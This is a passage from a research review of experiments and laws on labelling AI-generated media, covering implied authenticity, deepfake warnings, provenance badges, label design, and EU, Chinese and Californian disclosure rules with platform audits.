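Using the average gain of 0.019 for all unlabelled posts gives 17%. Both figures assume that the gain stays the same however many images carry labels, which is unlikely if viewers learn how reliable the labels are. The participants were also young (31 on average) and skilled at using the internet, so other people may respond differently.

Altay and Gilardi found no significant effect on unlabelled headlines, but their data do not rule out an effect as small as the German estimate. In their second experiment, unlabelled headlines gained 0.04 points, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.11. If ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the German effect would be about 0.09 points, which is inside that interval. That experiment was also a poor test because the team told everyone, including the group that saw no labels, that any AI-generated headline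 would be labelled. The control group therefore already had reason to think every headline was human-written.

The other evidence on images suggests that labels have a small effect on how people see unlabelled posts. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports that labelling only some posts made the rest seem more authentic. A follow-up experiment in *It Works When It Works* found limited evidence that labels made people more likely to think humans had made later unlabelled images.

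### Real photographs with false captions

More trust in real photographs is harmful when they accompany a false claim, as in some of the posts in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment. One group saw no labels, a second saw correct labels on all AI images, and a third saw some labels in the wrong places. The table shows how much belief in each kind of claim changed, in percentage points, when the feed contained labels. The figures are averages across the second and third groups, and are approximate because they come from the team's published statistical model.

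| | AI image | Real photograph |
|---|---|---|
| **True claim** | −5 | +1 (could be chance) |
| **False claim** | −3 | +3 |

The team considered three ways in which labels might work. They might make people think harder about the truth of every post, or only of labelled posts. Or people might use them as a shortcut, taking a label to mean that a claim is false and a missing label to mean it is true. The results fit the shortcut explanation best, although belief in true claims with real photographs did not reliably rise.

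Labels also made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. On a measure where zero means guessing, participants scored 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a barely significant difference. This result depends on the experiment's equal mix of all four kinds of post. News organisations rarely illustrate true stories with realistic AI images, so the largest loss in the table may matter little for news at present. Labels lowered belief in false posts with AI images about as much as they raised belief in false posts with real photographs. They would therefore reduce total belief in falsehoods only if the first kind were at least about as common as the second, which includes a common form of misinformation, old photographs with new captions.

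The instructions may have exaggerated the harm. Höltervennhoff and colleagues told the control group that posts might contain AI images, but did not label them. They told the other groups that the platform had a labelling system. The control group may therefore have been unusually suspicious of every picture, which may partly explain why the other groups believed miscaptioned photographs more.

In the group with wrong labels, a third of the AI images had no label and a third of the real photographs had one. Correct labels lowered belief in false posts with AI images by an estimated 4.5 percentage points or so, but the error-prone labels lowered it by an estimated less than 1 point. Missing labels alone should have removed only about a third of the benefit. People may have relied less on labels they thought were wrong, or trusted the unlabelled fakes more. The experiment introduced both kinds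 of error at once, so it cannot show which weakened the labels' effect more.

### Generic warnings and real videos

A warning that fakes exist gives people a reason to doubt everything they see, and it helps them only if they can find the fakes themselves. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Andrew Lewis and colleagues told 365 British adults that at least one of five short videos of the actor Tom Cruise was a deepfake, then asked them to identify it. Exactly one was fake, and only 21.6% of participants chose it alone. Another 45% chose more than one video, and the rest chose a single genuine one, so 78.4% wrongly chose at least one real video.

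The Independent's *Tom Cruise test shows people can't detect fake videos*, which covered an early version of the paper, reported that the warning raised correct identification of the deepfake from 10% to 20%. The comparison is misleading because the two groups answered different questions. The researchers asked unwarned people only whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary and, if so, in which video. In the published paper, 32.9% of those who had seen the deepfake said they had noticed something, compared with 34.1% of those who had seen only real videos. The 10% are presumably the people who then pointed to the deepfake. That would exclude anyone who found Cruise's face slightly odd but not worth mentioning, so the warning may not have made anyone better at spotting fakes.

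Warned viewers did somewhat better than guessing. Of those who chose exactly one video, 39.3% were right, compared with the 20% that chance would produce. But even fairly accurate viewers will reject a lot of real videos if fakes are rare. If π is the share of videos that are fake, $d_F$ the chance of recognising a fake and $d_T$ the chance of recognising a real video, the team's model gives

$$P(\text{fake} \mid \text{judged fake}) = \frac{d_F\,\pi}{d_F\,\pi + (1-d_T)(1-\pi)}$$

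If a viewer correctly identifies 65% of deepfakes and 65% of real videos, and one video in five is a deepfake, about 68% of the videos the viewer calls fake will be real. That share rises to about 98% if only one video in a hundred is a deepfake.

Participants in the Cruise experiment were told that there was a fake and asked to name one, so a wrong answer may have been only a guess and does not show that a warning makes people this distrustful. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) provides better evidence. In two online experiments, telling people about deepfakes did not help them spot manipulated videos, but made them more likely to disbelieve political videos, whether real or fake. Clark and Lewandowsky's generic warning also made viewers doubt a real recording.

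Teaching people what to look for may work better. Huang and Hu (2025), in *A Warning is Not Enough. Teach Me How to Spot Deepfakes*, found that tips on identifying deepfakes helped Americans detect them. But tips about visible defects will probably become less useful as AI video improves.

### The liar's dividend

Doubt about real recordings benefits people who have something to hide. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* explains that the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the liar's dividend. As deepfakes become more realistic, a politician can more plausibly claim that a genuine recording is fake. In The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026), Adam Rose of the Starling Lab for Data Integrity describes a broader version, in which people try to raise their own credibility by eroding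 trust in real images.

A false denial can succeed without convincing anyone completely. Take a supporter who thought there was a 20% chance that a politician took bribes, and who then sees a recording that would prove it if genuine. If the supporter thinks there is a 5% chance that the recording is fake, the chance of guilt becomes 96%:

$$0.05 \times 0.2 + 0.95 \times 1 = 0.96$$

If a denial raises the chance of a fake to 50%, the chance of guilt falls to 60%. The supporter still thinks the politician is probably guilty, but may now feel unsure enough to keep voting for them.

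Generic warnings make a politician's false claim that a real recording is fake more believable, because they cast doubt on every recording. Accurate labels could make it less believable. If a platform labels most fakes, the lack of a label is some evidence that the recording is real, so the implied authenticity effect can be useful. It is much less useful if viewers know that many fakes go unlabelled.

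If a platform wrongly labelled genuine footage as AI-generated, a politician who denied the footage was real would appear to have the platform's support. In Altay and Gilardi's experiments, human-written headlines lost credibility when they were wrongly labelled as AI-generated, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite work by Hameleers and Marquart in which people misused misinformation labels to discredit authentic content. One of the focus groups that Höltervennhoff and colleagues ran before their survey worried that wrong labels on historical photographs could lead people to question the Holocaust or the attacks of 11 September 2001. These label experiments did not include a public figure denying a real recording, so we can only infer how much labels would strengthen or weaken such a denial.

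### Which creators lose by disclosing AI?

People who disclose minor uses of AI may lose credibility because audiences assume that AI did everything. Altay and Gilardi's second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, gave some participants a definition of "AI-generated" before showing them headlines. The table shows how much the label changed ratings of accuracy and willingness to share, on six-point scales.

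| What participants read about the label | Effect of the label (points) |
|---|---|
| No definition | −0.10 |
| AI polished an article that a journalist had written | no reliable change |
| AI wrote a first draft from a journalist's sources | no reliable change |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | −0.08 |

The undefined label had about the same effect as the one that described full automation. If a newspaper put the undefined label on articles in which AI had only tidied a reporter's sentences, readers would therefore react much as if the articles had been labelled fully automated. Explaining the AI's role could avoid this. Altay and Gilardi also describe a study by Toff and Simon in which readers trusted labelled articles less, but the drop was much smaller when they could see a list of the sources the AI had used.

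Labels can also hurt creators who did not generate their images with AI. Höltervennhoff and colleagues recount that Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI info" after users complained that it had wrongly flagged their pictures. Their focus groups raised the same danger for artists and politicians, and one group wanted creators to be able to appeal. Audiences also seem to want disclosure while thinking less of those who provide it. Half of the 18 participants said they would view an image more negatively if it carried an AI label, yet in the survey that followed, 75.7% of the people who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms.

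Labels give creators a reason to hide their use of AI. In the German experiment, a labelled AI image lost 0.091 on the scale from 0 to 1, while an unlabelled one may have gained 0.011 from the labels on other posts. An AI image would therefore score about 0.10 higher if its creator hid the use of AI than if they disclosed it. Commercial creators who disclose also risk losing likes and clicks. If labels depend on creators' honesty, these losses fall on honest people, and deceptive posts look more authentic by comparison. Most focus group participants doubted that other users would disclose truthfully.

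A disclaimer on a political advertisement may affect voters' opinions of two candidates. If a candidate uses AI to attack an opponent, the disclaimer could protect the opponent by weakening the accusation. It could also make the candidate who paid for the advertisement look dishonest. Researchers therefore have to ask voters about both candidates to measure both effects.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot experiment gives some reason to expect such a penalty, because people who saw the chatbot's hidden instructions turned against the campaign behind it. But that disclosure revealed a deceptive motive, whereas a typical AI disclaimer reveals only how the advertisement was made.

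The penalty may also depend on what voters already know and want. LLRX's *Election misinformation & AI disclaimer wording* (2024) describes an AI-generated picture of Donald Trump kneeling in prayer, which he reposted. It raises the question of whether his supporters would care that the picture was not real, or only that it matched their idea of him. If they cared only about the match, a disclaimer would do him little harm among them. The same article mentions a candidate in India who published an AI video of his dead father endorsing him. Viewers who knew that the father had died did not need a disclaimer to know the video was artificial. A disclaimer would be more informative on a realistic video of a living opponent, and the sponsor of such a video would probably be harmed most by including one.

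## Do watermarks, provenance badges or better label designs work?

Provenance badges can reveal that a photograph was doctored, but they also make people doubt honest posts with incomplete provenance records. People rate longer or more detailed labels more highly, but there is little sign that these labels change belief or sharing. Experiments on these designs provide almost no evidence about emotional impact.

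### What the viewer sees

Viewers learn of an invisible watermark only through a platform's label. When someone uploads a picture, the platform's software looks for the pattern that the image generator added and, if it finds it, adds a label such as "AI info".

Each compatible camera or program that handles a file adds a signed entry to its C2PA history. A platform that reads the history can put an icon on the picture, often under the name Content Credentials. Clicking the icon opens a panel that lists who signed each entry, when, and what they did to the file. If somebody combined several pictures, the panel can show the originals too.

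Watermarks and provenance badges don't check the claim posted with a picture. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) used a real photograph in which the camera angle made a meteor seem to fall into a volcano's crater. The meteor probably landed about 10 kilometres away. A perfect file history would correctly confirm that a camera took the picture, but the caption saying that the meteor hit the volcano would still be false.

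A missing mark also proves little. Screenshots lose the file history, although invisible watermarks are designed to survive basic edits, according to OpenL's *Is This Image Real?*. Platforms also often strip these signals from uploads. OpenAI offers a public checker that looks for both kinds of mark, but it warns in its documentation, as summarised by rgb.ir, that "not detected" does not mean a person made the content. The watermark may have degraded, for instance, or another company's model may have made the picture.

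### Honest posts with flawed records

Feng and colleagues tested file histories on a copy of a Twitter feed with 595 adults in the United States and Britain. Participants saw nine posts, seven with images and two with videos. For each item, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with a claim about it and how much they trusted it to give reliable information. After a short illustrated explanation of the badges, they rated the same posts again, this time with an icon that opened a file history.

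About half of the participants saw only normal histories. The others saw a mixture, with two posts' histories marked "incomplete" and two marked "invalid". The icon changed colour for both markings. A history is incomplete if somebody edited the file in a program that does not support the standard, and invalid if somebody tampered with the record. The team did not explain these terms, because platforms seldom explain new labels.

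The table shows how much the average rating changed after the badges appeared, in points.

| File history | True claims: trust | True claims: belief | False claims: trust | False claims: belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, as on every other post | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.24 | −0.35 |
| Normal, among flawed ones | 0.19 | 0.20 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.45 | −0.66 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −1.24 | −0.68 | −0.57 |

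The rows cover different posts, so the best evidence on flawed records comes from comparing the same post across the two kinds of feed. For one genuine news article, trust was 0.48 points lower and belief 0.43 points lower when its history was incomplete instead of normal. For another, trust was 1.13 points lower and belief 1.16 points lower when its history was invalid.

Some suspicion of an invalid provenance record is reasonable, because somebody has interfered with it. But an incomplete record may mean only that a picture editor resized the photograph in an old program. Participants still judged the news itself by the state of the record. One wanted to replace "incomplete" with "something more condemning of the information". On average, participants rated their understanding of the badges at 4.11 out of 5, so people can misread a badge they think they understand.

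Even so, the badges helped people tell true claims from false ones overall. Among people who saw only normal histories, belief in true claims barely changed and belief in false ones fell by 0.35 points. In the mixed feeds, three of the five true posts and two of the four false ones had normal histories, which gives these average changes in belief:

$$\text{true: } \frac{3(0.20) - 0.45 - 1.24}{5} \approx -0.22 \qquad \text{false: } \frac{2(-0.25) - 0.86 - 0.57}{4} \approx -0.48$$

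The gap between true and false claims therefore widened by about 0.26 points in the mixed feeds, compared with 0.37 in the others, but true posts lost some credibility. The result depends on how many honest posts have flawed records, a number the team chose. If incomplete records were common on real news and rare on fakes, the badges could do more harm than good.

The experiment may also overstate how well the badges work. Everyone rated the posts first without badges and then with them, and no group rated them twice without badges, so some of the change may reflect second thoughts or a wish to please the researchers. This does not affect the comparison between incomplete and normal histories, because different people saw each. A couple of participants said they would have missed the icon if the team had not shown it to them beforehand. Two of the five authors worked at Adobe, which backs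 the standard.

Most of the benefit came from two doctored pictures, each assembled from several photographs. The panel showed viewers the original photographs, and belief in the claims about the pictures fell by 0.92 and 0.82 points. A picture that AI generated from a text prompt has no original, so its history could show little beyond the tool that made it. These large falls are therefore a poor guide to how a badge would affect belief in claims about fully synthetic images.

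A badge showing a normal history can also make a false claim slightly more believable. Judging by the published averages, belief in the meteor claim rose slightly after people saw the badge, presumably because it confirmed that the photograph was real. Similarly, in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, labels on AI images made miscaptioned real photographs more believable. The meteor result modestly supports the argument in Ziv's *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* (2026) that marks of genuineness create false confidence.

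The badge's design and name had no detectable effect on trust or belief. The team tested an icon alone, an icon with a name, and an icon with a name and further details, and tried four names, including "Content Credentials" and "Content History".

### Words printed on the picture

People can see a visible watermark without clicking on anything. In an August 2026 study in *Frontiers in Computer Science*, Yang, Liu, He and Chu showed 276 people a product page for a power bank or a perfume. The picture carried the words "AI-generated", the words "human-generated" or no mark. The results here come from *AI Images Only Lose Trust Once Someone Suspects They're Fake* (2026), an AI-written article in Pipeline Mag.

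The AI mark lowered the perceived authenticity of the power bank picture by 0.515 points, which was barely significant (*p* = 0.049). Across both products, the drop was 0.27 points and could be due to chance (*p* = 0.144). If equal numbers of people viewed each product, the mark had almost no effect on the perfume picture, but the difference between the products could also be due to chance. The study is weak evidence that the mark lowers perceived authenticity more for practical goods than for luxuries.

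Pipeline Mag also reports that people were more likely to buy after seeing the AI label. This claim is based on a direct effect of 0.308 points, which is the effect left after the researchers statistically removed the influence of authenticity and two other perceptions. It does not show that the label raised overall willingness to buy.

The "human-generated" mark had no significant effect on authenticity or the other two perceptions. If the groups were equal, fewer than 50 people saw each version of each page, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. *Human-made vs. AI-generated* cites earlier work in which "human-created" labels made content seem more beautiful and gave it more emotional impact than AI labels did, because they led people to think about the maker's effort. Few shoppers think about the effort behind a picture of a power bank, so product photographs are unlikely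 to show such a benefit. The earlier work compared the two labels with each other, so it does not show that the human label was better than having no label.

A credible mark of human origin would be most useful for real pictures that look artificial. Pipeline Mag describes a study by Rachel Banawa of the Nielsen Norman Group, a design consultancy, in which 77 American adults saw a company's homepage with either AI images or stock photographs. Ratings of the site did not reliably differ. People who suspected AI rated the site lower, even when the photograph was real, although Banawa published no significance test for this pattern. The same pattern appeared in Adena and colleagues' newsletter experiment. A file history showing that a camera took the picture could, in principle, remove the suspicion. However, in the feeds that Feng and colleagues tested, normal file histories raised trust in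 true posts only where other posts had flawed histories.

Results for authenticity are similar with video. In *From AI labels to trust*, Fu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) used OpenAI's Sora to make a video about the Pomodoro method, which divides work into timed sessions. Half of the 617 participants saw the words "AI-Generated Content/Synthetic Video" in white on black in the upper-left corner. The label covered about 5% of the frame and stayed on screen for the full 5 minutes and 24 seconds.

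The notice lowered perceived authenticity but had no significant direct effect on trust, willingness to use the advice or willingness to share the video. Fu and colleagues propose that lower perceived authenticity raises perceived risk, which reduces trust. They acknowledge that they measured all of these at the same time, after the video, so the data cannot establish the order. Trust may have held up because viewers could judge the advice for themselves, as they can with a labelled argument.

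The notice was about as prominent as a platform would accept, and the team excluded eight people who could not correctly identify which version they had seen. Inattention to the label is therefore unlikely to explain why it had no direct effect on sharing.

### More detail and stronger colours

People often prefer detailed labels, but preferring a label is different from being influenced by it. Gamage and colleagues compared ten designs and found no effect on engagement, although the design did affect how much people trusted the label, as *Unspectacular Feed* reports.

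*Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found the same split when labels varied in detail. The study showed 105 people, nearly all undergraduates, six AI-generated images with labels of three lengths. The shortest read "This image was created using Generative AI tools." A longer one added a description of the picture and the name of the model. The longest also included a note that AI images are often made for art or entertainment and "may not accurately represent real-world events".

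| Rating, from 1 to 5 | Longest label compared with shortest |
|---|---|
| Label is informative | +1.15 |
| Label is helpful | +0.98 |
| Label is clear | +0.70 |
| Label is trustworthy | +0.55 |
| Image is believable | no reliable change |
| Would like the post | no reliable change |
| Would share the post | no reliable change |

Every participant saw all three label lengths, and comparing them may have exaggerated the differences in how people rated the labels. Chen and colleagues conclude that platforms can add detail without losing engagement. Judging by the published statistics, the experiment would often have missed a change of 0.2 points in believability, so extra detail could still have a small effect. The experiment also included no unlabeled AI images, so it cannot show whether the labels had any effect.

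The longest label's wording may have weakened its effect, because it mentioned art and entertainment before it warned about accuracy. Wittenberg and colleagues tested a simple warning that an image "could mislead people", and it did lower belief.

Half of the images in Chen and colleagues' experiment showed sensitive scenes such as protests, police and robot troops, and half showed mountains, animals and portraits. People found the sensitive images 0.45 points less believable and wanted to look for more information about them. The effect of label detail did not differ between the two kinds of image. The experiment provides little evidence on whether labels fail on emotional content, because it had no condition without a label.

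Detailed disclosures can also lower trust. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment in which news readers saw disclosures that covered how an outlet used AI, who supervised it and who was accountable. Readers preferred the detailed versions and checked sources more often, but they trusted the news less and were less willing to subscribe. The stated reason for using AI also matters. The same paper summarises a study by Li and Lu in which people reacted better to an AI-generated news image when the outlet explained that it protected somebody's privacy than when it explained that it saved money. With either explanation, people still trusted the outlet less than when it used a photograph.

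Among design choices, concrete wording has the most promising result. Zheng, Gui and Ou (2026), in *Combating deepfakes*, varied the wording and colour of warnings on deepfake videos with 317 social media users in China. Concrete warnings lowered engagement with the videos and made people more inclined to verify them. Red increased the intention to verify only when the wording was concrete.

If the researchers split people evenly among the four combinations, each group had about 80 members, which is a small number for detecting how colour and wording interact. The effect on engagement is more notable, because a plain AI label had no reliable effect on intended sharing in Wittenberg and colleagues' much larger experiments. But the smaller study's labels warned about deepfakes, which suggests deception more strongly than "AI-generated" does. It also measured only whether people intended to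 check a video, and they may not follow through.

Zheng and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Feng and colleagues' advice that early provenance badges might do without colour, but the two are consistent if colour makes people suspicious of whatever they are looking at. That suspicion is useful when a platform has identified a deepfake, but misleading when the colour refers to a gap in a file's history, because viewers will suspect the picture itself.

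### Crediting the parts that AI changed

A label on a whole picture doesn't show whether AI corrected the colours or added a fake explosion. *Unspectacular Feed*, a November 2026 paper by LeeYouk and Karahalios, tests a more precise system. Creators draw around the areas that AI altered, select the techniques they used from a list and explain why they used AI. Viewers can open this record or switch to a version of the post that blurs the altered areas and prints the explanation over them. Users share the blurred version by default.

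Viewers can approve of a disclosure while distrusting the image it describes. Fifteen people rated nine posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and 26 of the 135 pairs of ratings combined high comfort with the disclosure and low trust in the image's authenticity. For a fully AI-generated image of a world leader, comfort averaged 3.53 out of 5 and trust averaged 1.73. A good label should have this effect, because honestly explaining how a fake was made gives viewers a reason to trust the explanation but not the image.

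Viewers said they were much more likely to share an example made without AI (3.40 out of 5) than a fully generated one (1.33). But the examples showed different scenes, and no group saw them without disclosures, so we can't tell whether the system caused the difference. Fifteen viewers are enough to learn how people use such a tool, but too few to measure how much it changes belief.

On the creators' side, another 15 people each prepared three posts, including one with an entirely AI-generated image of an airstrike. Only six marked nearly the whole image as AI-made, while three marked part of it and six marked nothing. One creator selected "audio cleanup" for all three posts, which contained only still images. A detailed record depends on creators filling it in accurately, and viewers may take the detail as a sign of accuracy.

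The system also ran a detector to catch undisclosed AI, but it was weakest on real photographs edited with AI, where precise credits matter most. In the team's test, it flagged only 35 of 100 of these photographs, compared with 73 of 100 fully generated images. It also wrongly flagged 9 of 200 real images.

### Feelings before and after the badge

Feng and colleagues measured trust and belief, not emotion or sharing, so their experiment doesn't show whether a provenance badge makes a frightening picture less frightening or an invented insult less hurtful. Chen and colleagues did not ask about emotions either, and Fu and colleagues used a video about time management, which was unlikely to provoke any.

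Badges may do little to change the immediate reaction, because the picture has already had its effect by the time a viewer notices the icon, opens the panel and reads it. A notice printed on the frame appears at the same time as the image. Blurring is the only one of these designs that takes effect before the viewer sees the image, so it could prevent distress even in people who would ignore a label.

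LeeYouk and Karahalios did not measure distress, and a study that did would need to separate the effect of the blur from that of the AI notice. Researchers could show people upsetting AI images blurred with an AI notice, blurred with a notice that mentions only disturbing content, or unblurred with the AI notice. People shown a blurred image could choose whether to reveal it, and all participants would then report how they felt. If both blurred versions reduced distress equally, the protection would come from hiding the picture rather than from disclosing that AI made it.

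## What do disclosure laws require, and do the findings support them?

The EU, China and California now require AI companies to mark what their tools produce, and the EU also requires professional users to label deepfakes visibly. Private individuals are exempt from the EU's labelling duty, so many deepfakes get a visible label only if a platform adds one. The experiments give lawmakers reason to expect that labels will somewhat reduce false belief among people who notice them, but much less reason to expect that labels will protect the people whom deepfakes insult or humiliate.

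### The rules in force

| Rule | Who has the duty | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Companies that provide AI generators | Machine-readable marks in text, images, audio and video | Applies since 2 August, and since 2 December to older systems |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Professional users of AI | Visible disclosure of deepfakes and some texts | Applies since 2 August |
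| EU Digital Services Act, Article 35(1)(k) | Platforms with over 45 million monthly EU users | Prominent markings, as one option for reducing risks | Applies since August 2023 |
| China's labelling measures | AI services, platforms and users | Visible and hidden labels | Apply since September 2025 |
| California AI Transparency Act | AI services with over a million monthly users | Hidden marks, an optional visible label and a detection tool | Applies since 2 August, with platform duties from January 2027 |

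Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that offer AI tools, to mark synthetic content so that software can recognise it. Deployers, the people and organisations that use the tools professionally, must disclose that a deepfake "has been artificially generated or manipulated" (European Union, *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*). The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Union, 2026) amended the Act to give providers of older systems until 2 December to add the marks. Nobody has to label deepfakes made before 2 August.

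The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these duties, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. Under the Commission's interpretation, a deepfake need not show a real person. A realistic video of an invented politician counts if such a person could plausibly exist, even if its maker did not mean to deceive anyone. A depiction of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not count, and colour correction does not usually turn a photograph into a deepfake.

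Viewers must be able to perceive the disclosure without special tools, no later than when they first see the content. A hidden watermark or a notice under layers of menus is therefore not enough. If people are likely to join a video midway, the deployer should repeat the notice where possible. Evidently satirical or artistic works can carry a less intrusive notice. AI-written text needs a label only if it informs the public about matters of public interest. Even then, it is exempt if a person has checked its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

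Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but enforcement has barely begun. Poland opened the EU's first national AI enforcement office on 28 October, and officials are still drafting common technical standards for marking, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). Meanwhile, companies can follow a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance (European Commission, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*).

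Parts of this design fit the experiments. Altay and Gilardi found that readers react to an unexplained AI label much as if AI had done everything, so exempting properly reviewed text avoids an unfair penalty. Early disclosure also makes sense because people in the polluted waterworks experiment took a source's credibility into account only if they knew about it while reading.

The findings support the rule for chatbots less well. Providers must tell people that they are talking to AI unless this is obvious. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, such a label did not reduce persuasion, but revealing the chatbot's instructions and aim cut it by about half. The Commission says AI agents should also disclose on whose behalf they act, but this still does not tell people what the agent is trying to make them do.

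### Who labels a private person's deepfake?

Suppose a man uses an AI app to make a realistic video of his mayor taking a bribe and posts it on his personal account. The app's provider must mark the file. The AI Act doesn't require the man to label it, because the European Commission lists deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and share on social media as exempt. He would lose the exemption if he regularly earned money from such posts, and other laws, such as defamation law, still apply.

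The platform has no duty under the AI Act either if it only distributes the video, although the Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels. The Digital Services Act (DSA) does require very large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to elections, public health and fundamental rights. Article 35(1)(k) suggests making realistic fakes "distinguishable through prominent markings" and giving users an easy way to indicate such content. As Rijsbosch and colleagues explain, this does not directly oblige platforms to label, but the Commission's election guidance recommends labelling and asks platforms to keep the label on reshared posts.

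Whether the mayor's video gets a visible label therefore depends mostly on the platform's policy and on whether the hidden mark survives until upload. The DSA's wording is broader than the AI Act's in that it covers manipulated images whatever tool made them. But neither provision covers an unaltered photograph with a false caption, such as the photograph of a 2014 fire that a post presented as Sean Combs's mansion burning.

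### China and California

China leaves platforms less choice. The Cyberspace Administration of China's 2025 measures require AI services to put hidden labels in files and visible labels on content that could mislead the public. Users must declare AI content when they post it, and platforms must check for the hidden labels. A platform marks a post as AI-generated if the hidden label confirms it, as possibly AI-generated if only the user says so, and as suspected if only the platform's own detection indicates it.

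The last category may drive viewers away from genuine videos, given how people reacted to ambiguous labels in Gong and colleagues' experiments.

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* was due to take effect in January 2026, but lawmakers delayed it until 2 August. Since then, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), large AI services have had to embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio and provide a free public detection tool. They must also offer users a visible disclosure, but a user who wants to deceive people can decline it.

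From 1 January 2027, large platforms in California must also detect provenance data in posts and show users whether AI made or altered the content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California AI Transparency Act including design requirements for large online platforms*. This duty is firmer than the EU's, but it doesn't help with files that have lost their provenance data. According to the National Law Review, the law also imposes duties on makers of cameras and other recording devices, in phases that run until 2028.

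### What platforms labelled in August and September 2026

To check what platforms do in practice, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube at the end of August. Most came from searches for words linked to the DSA's systemic risks, such as "war", "migrants" and "trump", and the rest came from searches for AI terms such as "deepfake". Three of the researchers then examined 500 randomly chosen posts, using criteria based on the Commission's guidelines, and found 75 deepfakes.

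Of the 400 posts from the risk-related searches, 43 were deepfakes, and 14 of those (33%) carried a platform's AI label. With so few posts, the true rate for similar content could be between about 20% and 48%. The deepfakes in the whole subset had a median of 160,000 views and included fabricated war footage and many depictions of politicians.

The team counted only posts with clear signs of AI, so it may have missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts in which the researchers found no clear signs carried a platform's AI label. The team also couldn't count deepfakes that platforms had already removed. The 33% figure also doesn't measure compliance with the AI Act, because many of the posts predate August 2026, providers of older tools had until December to add marks, and platforms that only distribute deepfakes have no duty to label them.

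In a second test on 21 September, the team asked ten popular AI tools for a realistic image or video of a person walking down a street, then uploaded the 17 resulting files to the platforms from an empty account. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%). The table compares this result with that of a test Mantzarlis ran earlier in 2026 for the publication Indicator, using fewer tools.

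| Platform | Uploads labelled in September | Earlier test | Must creators label realistic AI content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 (82%) | 14% | Yes, but not images |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 (59%) | about a third | Yes |
| X | 7 of 17 (41%) | not tested | No |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 (63%) | about half | Yes |

Two of the files carried only a visible watermark. Without their seven uploads, platforms labelled 34 of the remaining 52 (65%), all of which contained a signal software could read. The law's marking system is supposed to make such uploads easy to catch, but TikTok and YouTube, for example, labelled none of the OpenAI files. Seven of the 36 labels also seem to have appeared only in the post's description, which would not be clear enough if the platform were a deployer under the AI Act.

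Platforms did better on the test files than on the risky deepfakes, perhaps because people who post risky deepfakes often remove the marks or use tools that add none. The samples are too small and too different to be sure, but if this is the reason, the marking duty will help most with content that isn't meant to deceive.

### How much influence could these labels remove?

In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, a specific warning removed about 63% of a faked confession's effect on judgements of guilt. If platforms label a third of deepfakes and every label works as well as that warning, labelling removes about a fifth of deepfakes' total influence:

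$$\frac{1}{3} \times 0.63 = 0.21$$

The next table shows how the result changes when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Changed assumption | Influence removed |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| Half of viewers overlook the label | 11% |
| A label removes only two-fifths of a deepfake's influence | 13% |
| Unlabelled deepfakes gain an eighth of what labelled ones lose | 16% |
| Platforms label 61% of deepfakes | 38% |
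| Platforms label every deepfake | 63% |

The 21% is probably too high, mainly because a small "AI info" label gives less information than the warning in the experiment and competes for attention with the rest of the feed. In Adena and colleagues' newsletter experiment, only about one reader in nine noticed the caption on the AI image. The two-fifths in the table comes from Spearing and colleagues' first experiment with the faked witness, which was larger than Clark and Lewandowsky's.

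The calculation also assumes that labels do not change how people see unlabelled deepfakes. If a missing label makes a fake look more authentic, that is another reason 21% is too high. The one-eighth figure comes from the German experiment on implied authenticity, where the gain for unlabelled AI images was small and could be due to chance.

The deepfakes in the audit averaged 8 million views, 50 times the median, so a few posts accounted for most of the viewing. Counting all deepfakes equally could therefore misstate the share of viewers who see a label, which could be far above or below a third depending on whether platforms label those few posts.

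Other omissions make the 21% estimate too low. It leaves out visible watermarks and any fall in sharing, which would mean fewer people see a labelled deepfake. Both inputs are also uncertain. The lowest plausible values give about 7% and the highest give about 43%, although both inputs are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction.

All these figures are about judgements of guilt made within minutes of watching a video. Nobody can do the same calculation for anger or disgust, because no experiment has measured what share of those feelings an AI label removes.

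### Labels as a right to know

People may have a right to know that content is synthetic even if knowing does not change what they believe. A shopper who reads that a jumper is polyester and buys it anyway has still made a better-informed choice. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* take this position, stating that "People should know when they are interacting with AI". On this view, a label has not necessarily failed if a voter finds the labelled argument convincing.

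Machine-readable marks are useful even when viewers never see them. Platforms can use them to show less mass-produced AI content, and fact-checkers can use them to trace files. The improvement since the earlier upload test suggests that automatic detection can work well where signals survive.

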